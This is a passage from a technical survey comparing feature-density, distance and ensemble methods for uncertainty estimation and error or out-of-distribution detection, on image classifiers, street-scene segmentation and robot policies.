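DDU's density is much worse than the softmax entropy of an ordinary network, which needs no density model and no constraint on the features. Postels and colleagues report that these feature-space methods were nevertheless competitive at detecting OOD inputs. SNGP is the only one that beats softmax entropy on every measure here. Its AUROC gain over softmax entropy is three quarters of the ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10-C, but only about 40% of it on CIFAR-100-C.

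Even with better features, density did not identify errors better than softmax entropy. DCU, which fits Gaussians to features from contrastive training, had the most accurate classifier in the comparison, with 94.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images against 91.0% for the ensemble. Yet its rAULC on CIFAR-10-C was 0.706, about the same as for plain softmax entropy.

Postels and colleagues' set-up may have put DDU at a disadvantage. Their DDU classifier got 88.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, whereas the Wide-ResNets in the DDU paper got 96.0%. They also chose the strength of each method's constraint using the loss on held-out images. DDU's training loss doesn't involve its density, so this procedure didn't directly select for the features in which density works best.

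### Street scenes

A car's vision system could use uncertainty in semantic segmentation to mark the parts of a scene where its labels may be wrong. Postels and colleagues extended SNGP, DDU and MIR to this task. For DDU and MIR, the two density methods, they fitted 20 Gaussians, one per class, to the features at individual image locations, then interpolated the densities to get a value for each pixel.

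The tests used two kinds of shift. Cityscapes-C consists of real street photographs with the same artificial distortions as before. CARLA-C comes from a driving simulator. The sun was overhead in all its training scenes. In the test scenes, it dropped in steps to 5 degrees below the horizon, and increasing rain was added.

| Method | Cityscapes-C, AUROC | Cityscapes-C, rAULC | CARLA-C, AUROC | CARLA-C, rAULC |
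|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| Softmax entropy of one network | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU, density only | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

On CARLA-C, DDU's density is slightly worse than chance at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. This may be partly because fading light changes every pixel in a frame, including those the network still classifies correctly. If density falls about as much for an easy stretch of road as for a half-hidden pedestrian, it is little help in telling which of the two the network has misclassified.

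The ensemble's lead is much less clear here than on CIFAR. Plain softmax entropy has the highest rAULC on CARLA-C, and SNGP's rAULC is slightly higher than the ensemble's in both tests. SNGP is marginally behind softmax entropy in the paper's CARLA-C figures, although the text describes it as consistently better.

### Why unfamiliarity and mistakes come apart

Postels and colleagues attribute the poor ranking to the fact that a feature vector's position reflects information that has no bearing on whether the prediction is right, along with some that does. A bright pink lorry may lie far from every training image and still be clearly a lorry. A distant animal that could be a deer or a horse may lie among many similar training images, half of which the network gets wrong. Density ranks the lorry as more doubtful than the animal. Mistakes on such animals may be unavoidable. If so, they add to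 the error rate but not to regret, which is the excess error over the best possible predictor.

Mukhoti and colleagues, however, use density in DDU only to screen out unfamiliar inputs, and rely on softmax entropy for the rest. Ranking every prediction by density omits the softmax entropy step, which would flag the animal.

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Images | Mistakes |
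|---|---|---|
| Familiar, low entropy | 700 | 7 |
| Familiar, high entropy | 100 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar, low entropy | 100 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar, high entropy | 100 | 60 |

The user can reject 300 images. Density alone rejects the 200 unfamiliar ones and, if it doesn't distinguish the familiar groups, 100 others at random. About 5.9% of the accepted predictions are then wrong. Entropy alone rejects the 200 high-entropy images and 100 others at random, leaving 7.1% wrong. The combined rule rejects all three risky groups and leaves 1% wrong.

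That gain depends on the third row, where the network is confident and often wrong. If unfamiliar images were as easy as familiar ones, with 1 mistake among those with low entropy and 40 among those with high entropy, entropy alone would reach 1% by rejecting 200 images. The combined rule would need to reject 300, including 100 good predictions rejected only because the images were unfamiliar.

The reply therefore explains DDU's poor score but does not show that the full method beats softmax entropy. On CARLA-C, density hardly separated correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones, so a density threshold might reject both at about the same rate. Strong distortion could also push nearly every image below the threshold, and the method would then reject almost every prediction without ranking the rejected ones.

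### What evidence bears on the combined rule?

The comparisons discussed here mostly test density or softmax entropy alone. Postels and colleagues ranked predictions by density, and Hofman and colleagues ranked DDU's predictions by softmax entropy. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) point out that DDU has no single score for how likely a prediction is to be wrong, and that adding its two scores works poorly because the negative log density is usually much larger than the entropy and dominates the sum. They used the density to detect OOD images and scores from the softmax for all other tasks.

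Their benchmark fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with 18 methods and five random seeds each. For OOD images they used ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of distortion as CIFAR-10-C. They chose the second of five distortion strengths, which cut accuracy by 27%. DDU's density was the worst of all the methods at distinguishing distorted images from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. In 2026, Hofman and colleagues found a similar weakness on near-OOD ImageNet tests, where DDU did worse than a plain network.

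The Mahalanobis method came first in that test, but it had an advantage because Mucsányi and colleagues had fitted its layer weights on images distorted at exactly this strength. Deep ensembles overtook it at the third strength, as did shallow ensembles, which share one feature extractor among several output layers. At the fourth and fifth strengths, the Mahalanobis method did worse than an ordinary network.

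The methods ranked differently when predicting mistakes on clean images. Most, including the deep ensemble, had AUROCs within 0.014 of the ordinary network's, while Mahalanobis distance hardly separated right predictions from wrong ones. In selective prediction, every method except Mahalanobis averaged over 91% accuracy, and few beat the ordinary network. Hofman and colleagues' 2026 results on ImageNet also showed only a small gain from the ensemble. Feature distance is thus a poor guide to mistakes on familiar photographs, where an ensemble improves only slightly on a single softmax.

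Two of the benchmark's findings favour combining Mahalanobis distance with the softmax score. When Mucsányi and colleagues mixed clean and distorted images, Mahalanobis distance became better at predicting mistakes, because distorted images are both farther away and more often misclassified. The screening step in the worked example helped under the same condition. Mahalanobis distance also had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the ordinary softmax network's score, so the two carry largely separate information. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest pairing them, as DDU pairs density with entropy. This could improve predictions, but the low correlation doesn't guarantee it, because a random number would also be uncorrelated with the softmax score.

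The two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty, mutual information and average entropy, overlap far more. Their rank correlation was at least 0.78 in all 12 methods that give a spread of predictions, including ensembles. For ensembles, disagreement measures were also among the worst scores for predicting mistakes. Much of an ensemble's ability to rank its errors therefore comes from its averaged probabilities, and a density score used without the softmax has no equivalent of these.

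PostNet, which uses density to compute its predicted probabilities, was considerably better than the ordinary network at predicting mistakes on ImageNet. But it was less accurate, and Mucsányi and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared among models of similar accuracy. A less accurate classifier can make mistakes that are easier to detect, so a high error-ranking score doesn't by itself mean that a system is better.

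The results on CIFAR may not carry over to larger datasets. For nine of the benchmark's 13 measures, the correlation between method rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was below 0.5. For nearly all methods, the AUROC for predicting mistakes stayed almost constant on ImageNet as distortion cut accuracy to below 25%, whereas on CIFAR-10 it fell along with accuracy. Mahalanobis distance was the exception, with a poor AUROC throughout.

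### Density-Softmax

A threshold is one way to combine density with a softmax. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, multiply them instead, so that the network gives softer probabilities where training data are sparse. If g(z) is the vector of logits for features z and p(z) is the feature density, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the prediction is

softmax(p(z) · g(z))

Training has three stages:

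1. Train the classifier with cross-entropy and a gradient penalty like DUQ's, applied to the features.
2. Freeze the feature extractor, fit a normalising flow to the training features, and rescale its density.
3. Retrain the final layer with the density factor in place, so that its logits suit the factors that familiar images receive.

As with SNGP, an unfamiliar input and a familiar but ambiguous one can get the same confidence. This is a drawback when choosing data to label, but it suits error prediction, where either kind of uncertainty is a reason to doubt the prediction. Users can still tell the two kinds apart by checking the density and the unscaled softmax separately.

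DAEDL also multiplies the logits by a factor, but it uses the rescaled log density, while Density-Softmax uses the density itself. If two images' log densities differ by 10, one density is about 22,000 times the other. If Density-Softmax multiplies the logits of the image with the higher density by 1, it multiplies those of the other image by about 0.00005, which makes that prediction almost uniform. The rescaling therefore largely determines how quickly confidence falls.

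Bui and Liu also offer a proof that the factor lowers calibration error whenever the ordinary softmax is overconfident at every confidence level. As stated, the proof does not account for the factor lowering confidence too far. For example, a network that is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.91 becomes worse calibrated if the factor lowers its confidence to 0.6.

In their experiments, calibration was good where it usually fails. They used Wide-ResNets for CIFAR and ResNet-50s for ImageNet, and their ensembles had four members. The table gives expected calibration errors:

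| Test images | Ordinary network | SNGP | Ensemble of four | Density-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.153 | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.060 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0.086 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.239 | 0.092 | 0.138 | 0.089 |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.042 |

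Density-Softmax has the lowest calibration error on all three distorted sets, though its lead over SNGP is small on two of them. On clean images, the ensemble's calibration error is equal or lower, and its accuracy is higher (82.7% against 80.8% on CIFAR-100). DDU's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C was 0.153, the same as the ordinary network's, because DDU doesn't use its density score to compute its probabilities and Bui and Liu ran it without temperature scaling.

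Prediction with Density-Softmax on CIFAR-10 took 0.5% longer than with an ordinary network and about a third as long as with the ensemble. Training takes longer than for an ordinary network, partly because of the gradient penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with the strongest defocus blur dropped from 91.2% to 78.6%. Removing only the density factor raised the calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 0.01 to 0.03.

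The main results don't include a measure of whether wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones, and a network can be well calibrated on distorted images even if they don't. For example, a network that is right on 76% of distorted images could have a calibration error of zero by giving every image a confidence of 0.76, but that confidence wouldn't help find the mistakes. Log loss is more informative because it is lower when probabilities are both calibrated and different for right and wrong predictions. On CIFAR-10-C, Density-Softmax had a log loss of 0.68, compared with 0.81 for the ensemble. On ImageNet-C, the losses were 2.81 and 2.82. Density-Softmax was also more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, at 79.2% compared with 77.9%, so part of its lower loss there probably comes from making fewer mistakes.

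## Do large pretrained models narrow the gap?

Most tests of distance and density scores use networks trained on one fairly small dataset. Developers now often start with a model pretrained on a large, varied dataset and fine-tune it on their own data. This could favour feature-space scores, because broad training may preserve distinctions that training on a small dataset discards, and so make feature collapse less common. For example, a network that first learned to name hundreds of bird species needed to use beak shape, which a network trained only to sort ten categories can ignore.

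Pretraining also changes how ensembles are built. Few developers can afford to train several large models from scratch, so they may fine-tune one pretrained model several times, as Hofman and colleagues did for ImageNet. The gap between a single-network score and the ensemble could then narrow partly because the ensemble is weaker.

### Pretraining data and joint training

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, varied the training of DUE and NatPN. NatPN is a successor to PostNet that also bases its uncertainty on feature density. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 after different kinds of pretraining and averaged their OOD detection scores over five datasets, including house numbers, faces and microscope images of tissue. The OOD scores in the table are out of 100.

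| Pretraining data | NatPN, accuracy | NatPN, OOD score | DUE, accuracy | DUE, OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 85.8 | 72.4% | 80.0 |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 78.5 | 63.9% | 72.4 |
| All of CIFAR-100, with strong noise | 72.5% | 73.5 | 72.1% | 74.9 |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 76.9 | 76.4% | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 89.1 | 82.4% | 90.2 |

Pretraining on ImageNet gave the best result in every column. Compared with no pretraining, it raised the OOD score by 10 points for DUE but only 3 for NatPN, whose score without pretraining had a margin of error of 2. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself raised DUE's score by less than 2 points and lowered NatPN's by 9, so the benefit of ImageNet came from its broader data rather than from an extra round of training.

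Charpentier and colleagues also found that training the network and its uncertainty layer jointly did better on most measures than training only that layer on a frozen network. Giving the two parts separate learning rates improved OOD detection and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities for both methods. These gains aren't available to a user who adds a score to a finished model, and retraining a large model to get them loses some of the savings over an ensemble.

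Bi-Lipschitz constraints helped less than ImageNet pretraining. They reduced feature collapse, mostly through the residual connections, but did not significantly improve OOD detection on CIFAR-100. They also lowered accuracy on shifted data. For example, a network trained on plain digits did worse on coloured digits when it had to keep colour in its features. The main results include no ensemble, so they show that pretraining helps these methods but not whether it narrows the gap with ensembles.

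### Why feature length distorts the Mahalanobis distance

Good pretrained features don't guarantee a good distance score. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) applied the plain Mahalanobis distance to two pretrained vision transformers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. A SwinV2 with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet accepted 58% of the OOD images in NINCO, while a ViT with 84.5% accuracy accepted 31%.

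They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class's features follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared length has

mean = tr Σ + ‖μ‖², variance = Σ_i (2λ_i² + 4λ_i μ_i²)

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th eigenvector of Σ, and μ_i is the component of the mean in that direction. With many features, the spread is usually small compared with the average, which is why samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell. The SwinV2's feature lengths varied far more than its fitted Gaussians predicted, both within classes and between them.

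This matters because the Mahalanobis method uses one covariance for all classes. Suppose class A's features have a length of about 2 and class B's about 10. Along some direction in which both class means are zero, each class's standard deviation is a tenth of its length, or 0.2 for A and 1 for B. The shared standard deviation is √((0.04 + 1)/2) = 0.72. The table shows how far two images lie from their nearest class mean in this direction.

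| Image | Displacement | In its own class's standard deviations | In shared standard deviations | In shared standard deviations, after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar image near class A | 0.8 | 4 | 1.1 | about 3.7 |
| Ordinary image of class B | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | about 2 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the unfamiliar image as the more normal of the two because its feature vector is short. Dividing every feature vector by its length fixes the ranking. Mahalanobis++ does this to the training features before computing the means and covariance, and to each new input's features before scoring. Sun and colleagues had already used the same division for nearest neighbours.

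The problem is clearest with single-colour images, which tend to produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. With the SwinV2, the plain distance accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images. Normalising the features reduced that to zero sets. The ViT that did well without normalisation already had classes with similar variances, and normalising did not change that.

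### Results on 44 image networks

Müller and Hein tested 44 publicly available ImageNet networks on five OOD sets. Normalisation lowered the average share of OOD images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9% with the plain Mahalanobis distance, and from 41.8% to 38.9% with the relative Mahalanobis distance. The share was 52.7% with the largest softmax probability. Normalisation made the plain distance worse on only three networks. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, it lowered the share from 95.5% to 44.5%, far more than the average drop.

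Some of the architectures appear both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted, so lower is better.

| Network | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | No | 58.8% | 46.3% | 37.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Yes | 36.5% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
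| SwinV2-B | No | 62.4% | 47.9% | 40.1% |
| SwinV2-B | Yes | 43.4% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | No | 59.7% | 51.5% | 46.7% |
| DeiT3-B | Yes | 55.9% | 39.8% | 32.5% |

Pretraining helped the softmax as well as the distances. For ConvNeXtV2 and SwinV2, it lowered the softmax's share by 22 and 19 percentage points, compared with 17 and 13 for Mahalanobis++. For DeiT3, it lowered the softmax's share by 4 points and that of Mahalanobis++ by 14. An ensemble averages softmax outputs, so it would probably benefit from pretraining too. Better features therefore don't by themselves imply a smaller gap.

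Mahalanobis++ had a larger advantage over the softmax on CIFAR-100. With a small ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Mahalanobis++ accepted 19% of OOD images and the softmax accepted 52%. With a ResNet-18, Mahalanobis++ accepted 73% and the softmax 81%.

These tests compare Mahalanobis++ only with other single-network scores, so they don't measure the gap between it and an ensemble. Hofman and colleagues' *probly* benchmark included an ensemble of ten fine-tuned ResNet-50s, which beat DDU on ImageNet. But DDU fits a separate covariance to each class, and Müller and Hein write that attempts to use such Gaussian mixtures on already trained ImageNet networks have so far been unsuccessful. DDU's result therefore doesn't show how a normalised distance with a shared covariance would compare with an ensemble.

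### Was the unfamiliar image in the pretraining data?

Pretraining also makes it harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar. The categories in SSB-hard, one of the five OOD sets, come from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on that collection has probably learned from labelled photographs of them. Charpentier and colleagues pretrained their best networks on ImageNet, and one of their OOD sets, STL-10, consists of images taken from ImageNet.

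Such overlap could inflate the results, because the network may already have learned to separate the OOD categories from the in-distribution ones. A high score would then show that the network can recognise categories from pretraining that the current task leaves out, and it might do worse on categories it has never seen. Even with the overlap, SSB-hard was the hardest of the five sets for Mahalanobis++ on all three pretrained networks in the table, which accepted between 47% and 63% of its images. Outsiders can't check for overlap when a developer doesn't publish the pretraining data.

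Some OOD sets also contain objects from the familiar categories, so a detector that correctly accepts those images is marked wrong. Normalisation lowered the average share of OOD images accepted by 10.9 percentage points on NINCO, whose makers had checked for such images, compared with 7.6 on the five sets together.

### Robot policies: density against an ensemble

Vision-language-action policies are large pretrained models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles with density-based detectors on such policies. They built each ensemble by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained policy, usually two, on the same data in different orders.

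These policies plan a movement by flow matching. They start from random numbers and shift them towards a plan in ten small steps, with the network predicting a velocity at each step. The ensemble score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), works as follows for two policies:

1. Draw random numbers and follow the path that one policy takes from them.
2. At each step, compute the squared difference between the velocities that the two policies predict at the same point.
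3. Multiply it by s/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the path completed. This weight is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at the last step.
4. Average over the steps, then repeat along the other policy's path and average the two results.

The weights come from a derivation based on mutual information, which equals the members' average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ensemble's mean prediction. The average divergence between pairs of members is at least as large as the mutual information. Römer and colleagues prove that, for ideal flows, the weighted velocity difference equals the divergence between two members. VFD therefore estimates an approximate upper bound on mutual information.

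They then used the score to warn of failures while a robot was working. VFD reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, which is the average of its accuracy on failed runs and on successful ones. The best competitor, a density score from a normalising flow fitted to features of the policy's training observations, reached 64%. It raised false alarms on 42% of successful runs, against 19% for VFD. If these averages cover the same runs, the density score caught slightly more failures, about 70% against 63%. Its weakness was that it flagged harmless novelty, such as a pan or pieces of fruit in the background of the unfamiliar scenes in the real-world tests.

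A two-policy ensemble is also small. On the real robot, going from two policies to four raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% and the extra time per prediction from 89 to 251 milliseconds. Matching a two-policy ensemble is therefore easier than matching the best ensemble a developer could build.

### Robot policies: distance against an ensemble

Keller and colleagues compared their distance-based score with VFD on SmolVLA, one of the policies Römer and colleagues had used. Their score ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as VFD did. They tested two versions, one using features from the vision-language part of the policy and one using features from the part that plans movements. The table compares both versions with VFD from two policies.

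| Test | Vision-language features | Movement features | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate after 75 requests for demonstrations | 65.7% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Extra GPU time per round of requests | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 44 minutes |
| AUROC for detecting altered starting observations | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC for predicting failure on altered observations | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning the second policy took 35 of VFD's 44 minutes, and scoring took the other 9. Requesting demonstrations at random gave a success rate of 54.7%, and using another ensemble score gave 64.4%. Three training runs are too few to show which uncertainty score is best. Some of the distance score's success may also come from avoiding repeats. None of its requests were for demonstrations the policy already had, whereas an average of 69 of VFD's 75 requests were for new ones.

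The altered observations show which changes the features preserve. When an instruction named objects that were missing from the scene, scores based on the separate image and text inputs stayed at chance, because each input was familiar on its own. Scores computed after the network had combined the inputs detected the mismatch, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the vision-language score and 1.00 for the movement score. But when the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 centimetres, the vision-language score was at chance (0.50), and VFD and the movement score both reached 0.62. A score computed directly from the reported position detected the error perfectly, so the error was detectable in the input but barely affected the larger feature vector.

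These results don't contradict density's poor performance in the failure-warning test. Keller and colleagues used later features, mostly scored starting situations, and did not test whether their score warns of failure during a run. They also acknowledge the lack of simpler distance or density baselines as a limitation, so their tests can't show whether an ordinary Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance would have done as well.

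In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) used a Mahalanobis distance to warn of failures in two other pretrained policies. Flow matching starts from random noise, which also affects the features, so they used the same noise for every observation. They fitted a separate mean and covariance to each position in the planned sequence of movements and used the largest distance as the score. Density scores computed from the same features were no better on average at giving precise, early warnings, and they required extra training.

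The distance was less accurate than a check, which needs no features, of whether each new plan agrees with the unexecuted part of the last one. With one policy on a large simulated benchmark, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.87 for the distance and 0.96 for the check. With the other policy, the areas were 0.64 and 0.75. The distance was more useful when a robot kept repeating the same failed action, because the robot's plans then agreed with one another. Seligmann and colleagues combined the two signals, which slowed the policies by about 2% or less. Their main comparison did not include an ensemble, so it does not measure the gap between this distance and deep ensembles.

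### Language models

For text, Liu and colleagues compared SNGP on BERT with an ensemble, and the two were nearly level at recognising requests outside the known services. But BERT is small by today's standards, and in that test it classified requests rather than writing answers. A chatbot generates its answer one token at a time, with new features at each step, so a density score would also need a rule for choosing or combining them. The BERT result therefore can't show whether feature density would match an ensemble at flagging a chatbot's unreliable answers.

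## What does an ensemble measure that distance and density miss?

An ensemble's disagreement depends on what its members predict for an input, whereas distance and density depend only on where the input lies relative to the training data. Disagreement and distance usually rise together, because networks trained from different starting weights tend to give different answers where they have seen little data. But members can also agree where there is no data and disagree where there is plenty, so an ensemble and a density score can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders even when both are working as designed.

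### Where disagreement comes from

A network with millions of weights can fit its training data in many ways. The resulting functions give nearly the same predictions on the training examples but may differ elsewhere. Researchers picture the possible weight settings as a loss landscape, in which each setting is a location and its loss is the height. The low regions are called modes, and ensemble members that start from different random weights usually end up in different modes.

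In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found that networks trained from different random starts made clearly different predictions. Predictions were much more similar among snapshots from a single training run, or among networks with weights sampled near the final ones. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that methods covering several modes consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. This may be why fine-tuning copies of one pretrained network gives a weaker ensemble, since every copy starts from the same weights.

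### A regression where density and disagreement conflict

Suppose an engineer measures how far a spring stretches under a force x. Five measurements use x = 1 (a pull) and five use x = −1 (a push), and each measured stretch y has noise with variance 1. The engineer fits y = wx, with no intercept, because a spring without a load doesn't stretch. The least-squares slope has variance 1/Σx² = 1/10, so the prediction wx has variance x²/10.

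| Force x | Measurements at x | Distance to the nearest measurement | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |

Distance and density both give a higher uncertainty at x = 0 than at x = 1, because there are no measurements at 0. The variance is lower at x = 0. Every line through the origin predicts 0 there, so not knowing the slope creates no uncertainty in the prediction.

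That certainty is justified only if the relationship really is a straight line through the origin, which these measurements can't confirm. The function 5(1 − x²) is 0 at both 1 and −1 but 5 at x = 0. Adding it to the true relationship would leave all ten measurements unchanged and make the prediction at 0 wrong by 5. The variance at 0 therefore depends on which functions the model allows:

| Model | Variance at x = 0 | Variance at x = 1 |
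|---|---|---|
| y = wx | 0 | 0.1 |
| y = b + wx | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| y = b + wx + cx² | Unlimited | 0.2 |

In the last model, the data determine the sum b + c but not b, which is the prediction at 0. This is the only model in which the variance ranks the two points as density does. Density and distance thus behave like the uncertainty of a very flexible model, in which the function's value at one point gives little information about its value far away. SNGP makes this assumption explicit in its kernel. A neural network is also flexible, but its architecture and training bias it towards some functions over others. Disagreement can be more informative than density where this bias is correct, but density can flag errors that disagreement misses where the bias is wrong.

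A deep ensemble wouldn't reproduce the variance x²/10, however. With one slope to fit, the loss has a single minimum, so members trained on the same ten measurements would all find the same slope and make identical predictions. The ensemble would show that variance only if each member were trained on its own set of noisy measurements. Random initialization captures only the uncertainty from having several functions that fit the same data.

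In the last model, random starts do make the members disagree. Because x² = 1 at every measurement, gradient descent changes b and c by the same amount, so b − c keeps its starting value. Members that start with different values of b − c end with different predictions at x = 0. How much they differ depends on how widely the starting weights are spread, so even here the data alone don't determine the size of the disagreement.

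### Why one member can reverse the ensemble's order

The earlier four-member ensemble example showed that a single network can rank a contested input as less uncertain than an ambiguous one. The proposition by Mukhoti and colleagues gives a lower bound on this reversal for any two inputs when the first has mutual information more than δ higher than the second and their predictive entropies differ by at most ε. Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and the members' average entropy, so the average entropy must be more than δ − ε lower for the first input. The same must then be true of the softmax entropy from at least one member.

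Take an ensemble of ten-class classifiers and three inputs:

| Input | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Average member entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| More unfamiliar | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

At least one member's entropy is at least 0.25 lower for the unfamiliar input than for the ambiguous one. Between the ambiguous input and the more unfamiliar one, predictive entropy differs by 0.90 and mutual information by only 0.75, so the proposition does not guarantee that any member gives the more unfamiliar input the lower entropy.

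The proposition doesn't establish how many members reverse the order, and it assumes the ensemble's order is correct. That assumption was reasonable in the one-dimensional tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, because mutual information was high only where there were no training data. But for the spring, lines with different slopes would all give the same prediction at x = 0, whether or not it was right. The claim that feature density recovers the ensemble's order is supported by experiments, not by the proposition.

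### Disagreement as an estimate of regret

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) that the common measures of disagreement estimate regret, which is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor for the same input. Under log loss, regret is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, where p is the true distribution over classes and q is the predicted one. The best possible predictor's loss is the entropy of p, which is the aleatoric part of the model's expected loss.

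They illustrate the difference with two images:

| Image | True probability of "cat" | Predicted probability of "cat" | Unavoidable loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Clear, but the model is unsure | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 |

A user should reject the ambiguous image first if the goal is to avoid high losses, but pick the clear one if the goal is to find predictions that a better model could improve.

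Mutual information estimates the regret of the averaged prediction. It equals the expected regret if one ensemble member has the right probabilities and each member is equally likely to be that one. This is because the regret when member m is right is the divergence from p_m to the average, and mutual information is the mean of this divergence over the members. For squared loss, the corresponding quantity is the variance of the members' predictions. In the spring example, the expected regret is therefore x²/10 if the relationship is a line through the origin.

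Regret also depends on the loss. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55, the regret is 0.29 under log loss. It is zero under 0/1 loss, which counts only wrong class predictions, because the model picks the most probable class.

### The best score for OOD detection

The best possible score for OOD detection is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), where p_ood(x) is the density of OOD inputs and p_id(x) is the density of in-distribution ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, thresholding this ratio detects the most OOD inputs at any given rate of false alarms. The ratio doesn't involve the labels, the loss or the model's predictions.

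If OOD inputs are spread evenly, p_ood is constant, and ranking inputs by low density is the same as ranking them by the ratio of OOD density to in-distribution density, the best possible score. This helps explain why density can do so well on OOD benchmarks. Sun and colleagues assume an even spread in their proof for nearest neighbours. When OOD inputs are concentrated in certain places, density alone can miss them. Two inputs might both have an in-distribution density of 0.01, while one has an OOD density of 0.001 and the other 0.1. Their ratios are 0.1 and 10, but they get the same density score.

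Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish the ratio from a classifier's epistemic uncertainty because only epistemic uncertainty vanishes as training data accumulate. With a million measurements at x = 1 and x = −1, the variance of the spring's predicted stretch at x = 3 falls from 0.9 to 0.000009, but x = 3 is still as far from every measurement as before.

When Paplhám and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training labels from 2,000 to 10,000, a network's mean log-loss regret on test images fell from 2.19 to 0.59.

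On many OOD benchmarks, regret is undefined because an image from outside the known classes has no true class probabilities to compare the prediction with. Success at detecting such images is therefore not evidence that a score measures regret.

Paplhám and colleagues also built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew every quantity exactly. The true curve oscillates quickly on the left, the training data have a gap, and the noise is largest on the right. For each of three goals, they used the best possible score to reject 20% of the inputs. The score for avoiding high losses rejected noisy inputs, the score for avoiding regret rejected inputs where the fitted curve was wrong, and the score for OOD detection rejected inputs where training data were sparse. For any two goals, at most 35% of the inputs rejected for at least one were rejected for both.

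### Fourteen methods, ranked by regret

Regret is hard to measure because most datasets have only one label per input. CIFAR-10H is an exception, with about fifty human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Paplhám and colleagues treated each class's share of an image's labels as its true probability and compared 14 uncertainty methods on ResNet-18s, including an ensemble of five.

To test each method's epistemic score, they accepted images in order from least to most uncertain and averaged the regret of the accepted images over all acceptance rates. They then rescaled the result so that 0 is the best possible order and 1 is a random one. The table gives this ordering score and the average before rescaling, both for log loss:

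| Method | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | Regret ordering (lower is better) | Average regret (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.902 | 0.929 | 0.478 | 0.136 |
| DDU, feature density | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.438 | 0.156 |
| SNGP | 0.816 | 0.852 | 0.370 | 0.122 |
| PostNet | 0.837 | 0.888 | 0.576 | 0.319 |
| Evidential network | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.153 | 0.814 |

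SNGP was 12th of the 14 methods at near-OOD detection and third at ordering images by regret. Across all methods, the rank correlation between regret ordering and OOD detection was only 0.18 for near-OOD inputs and 0.04 for far-OOD inputs. Random variation in training doesn't explain these low correlations, since regret rankings from different random seeds correlated at 0.93. NatPN came last on all three rankings, and leaving it out lowers the correlations to about −0.03 and −0.20.

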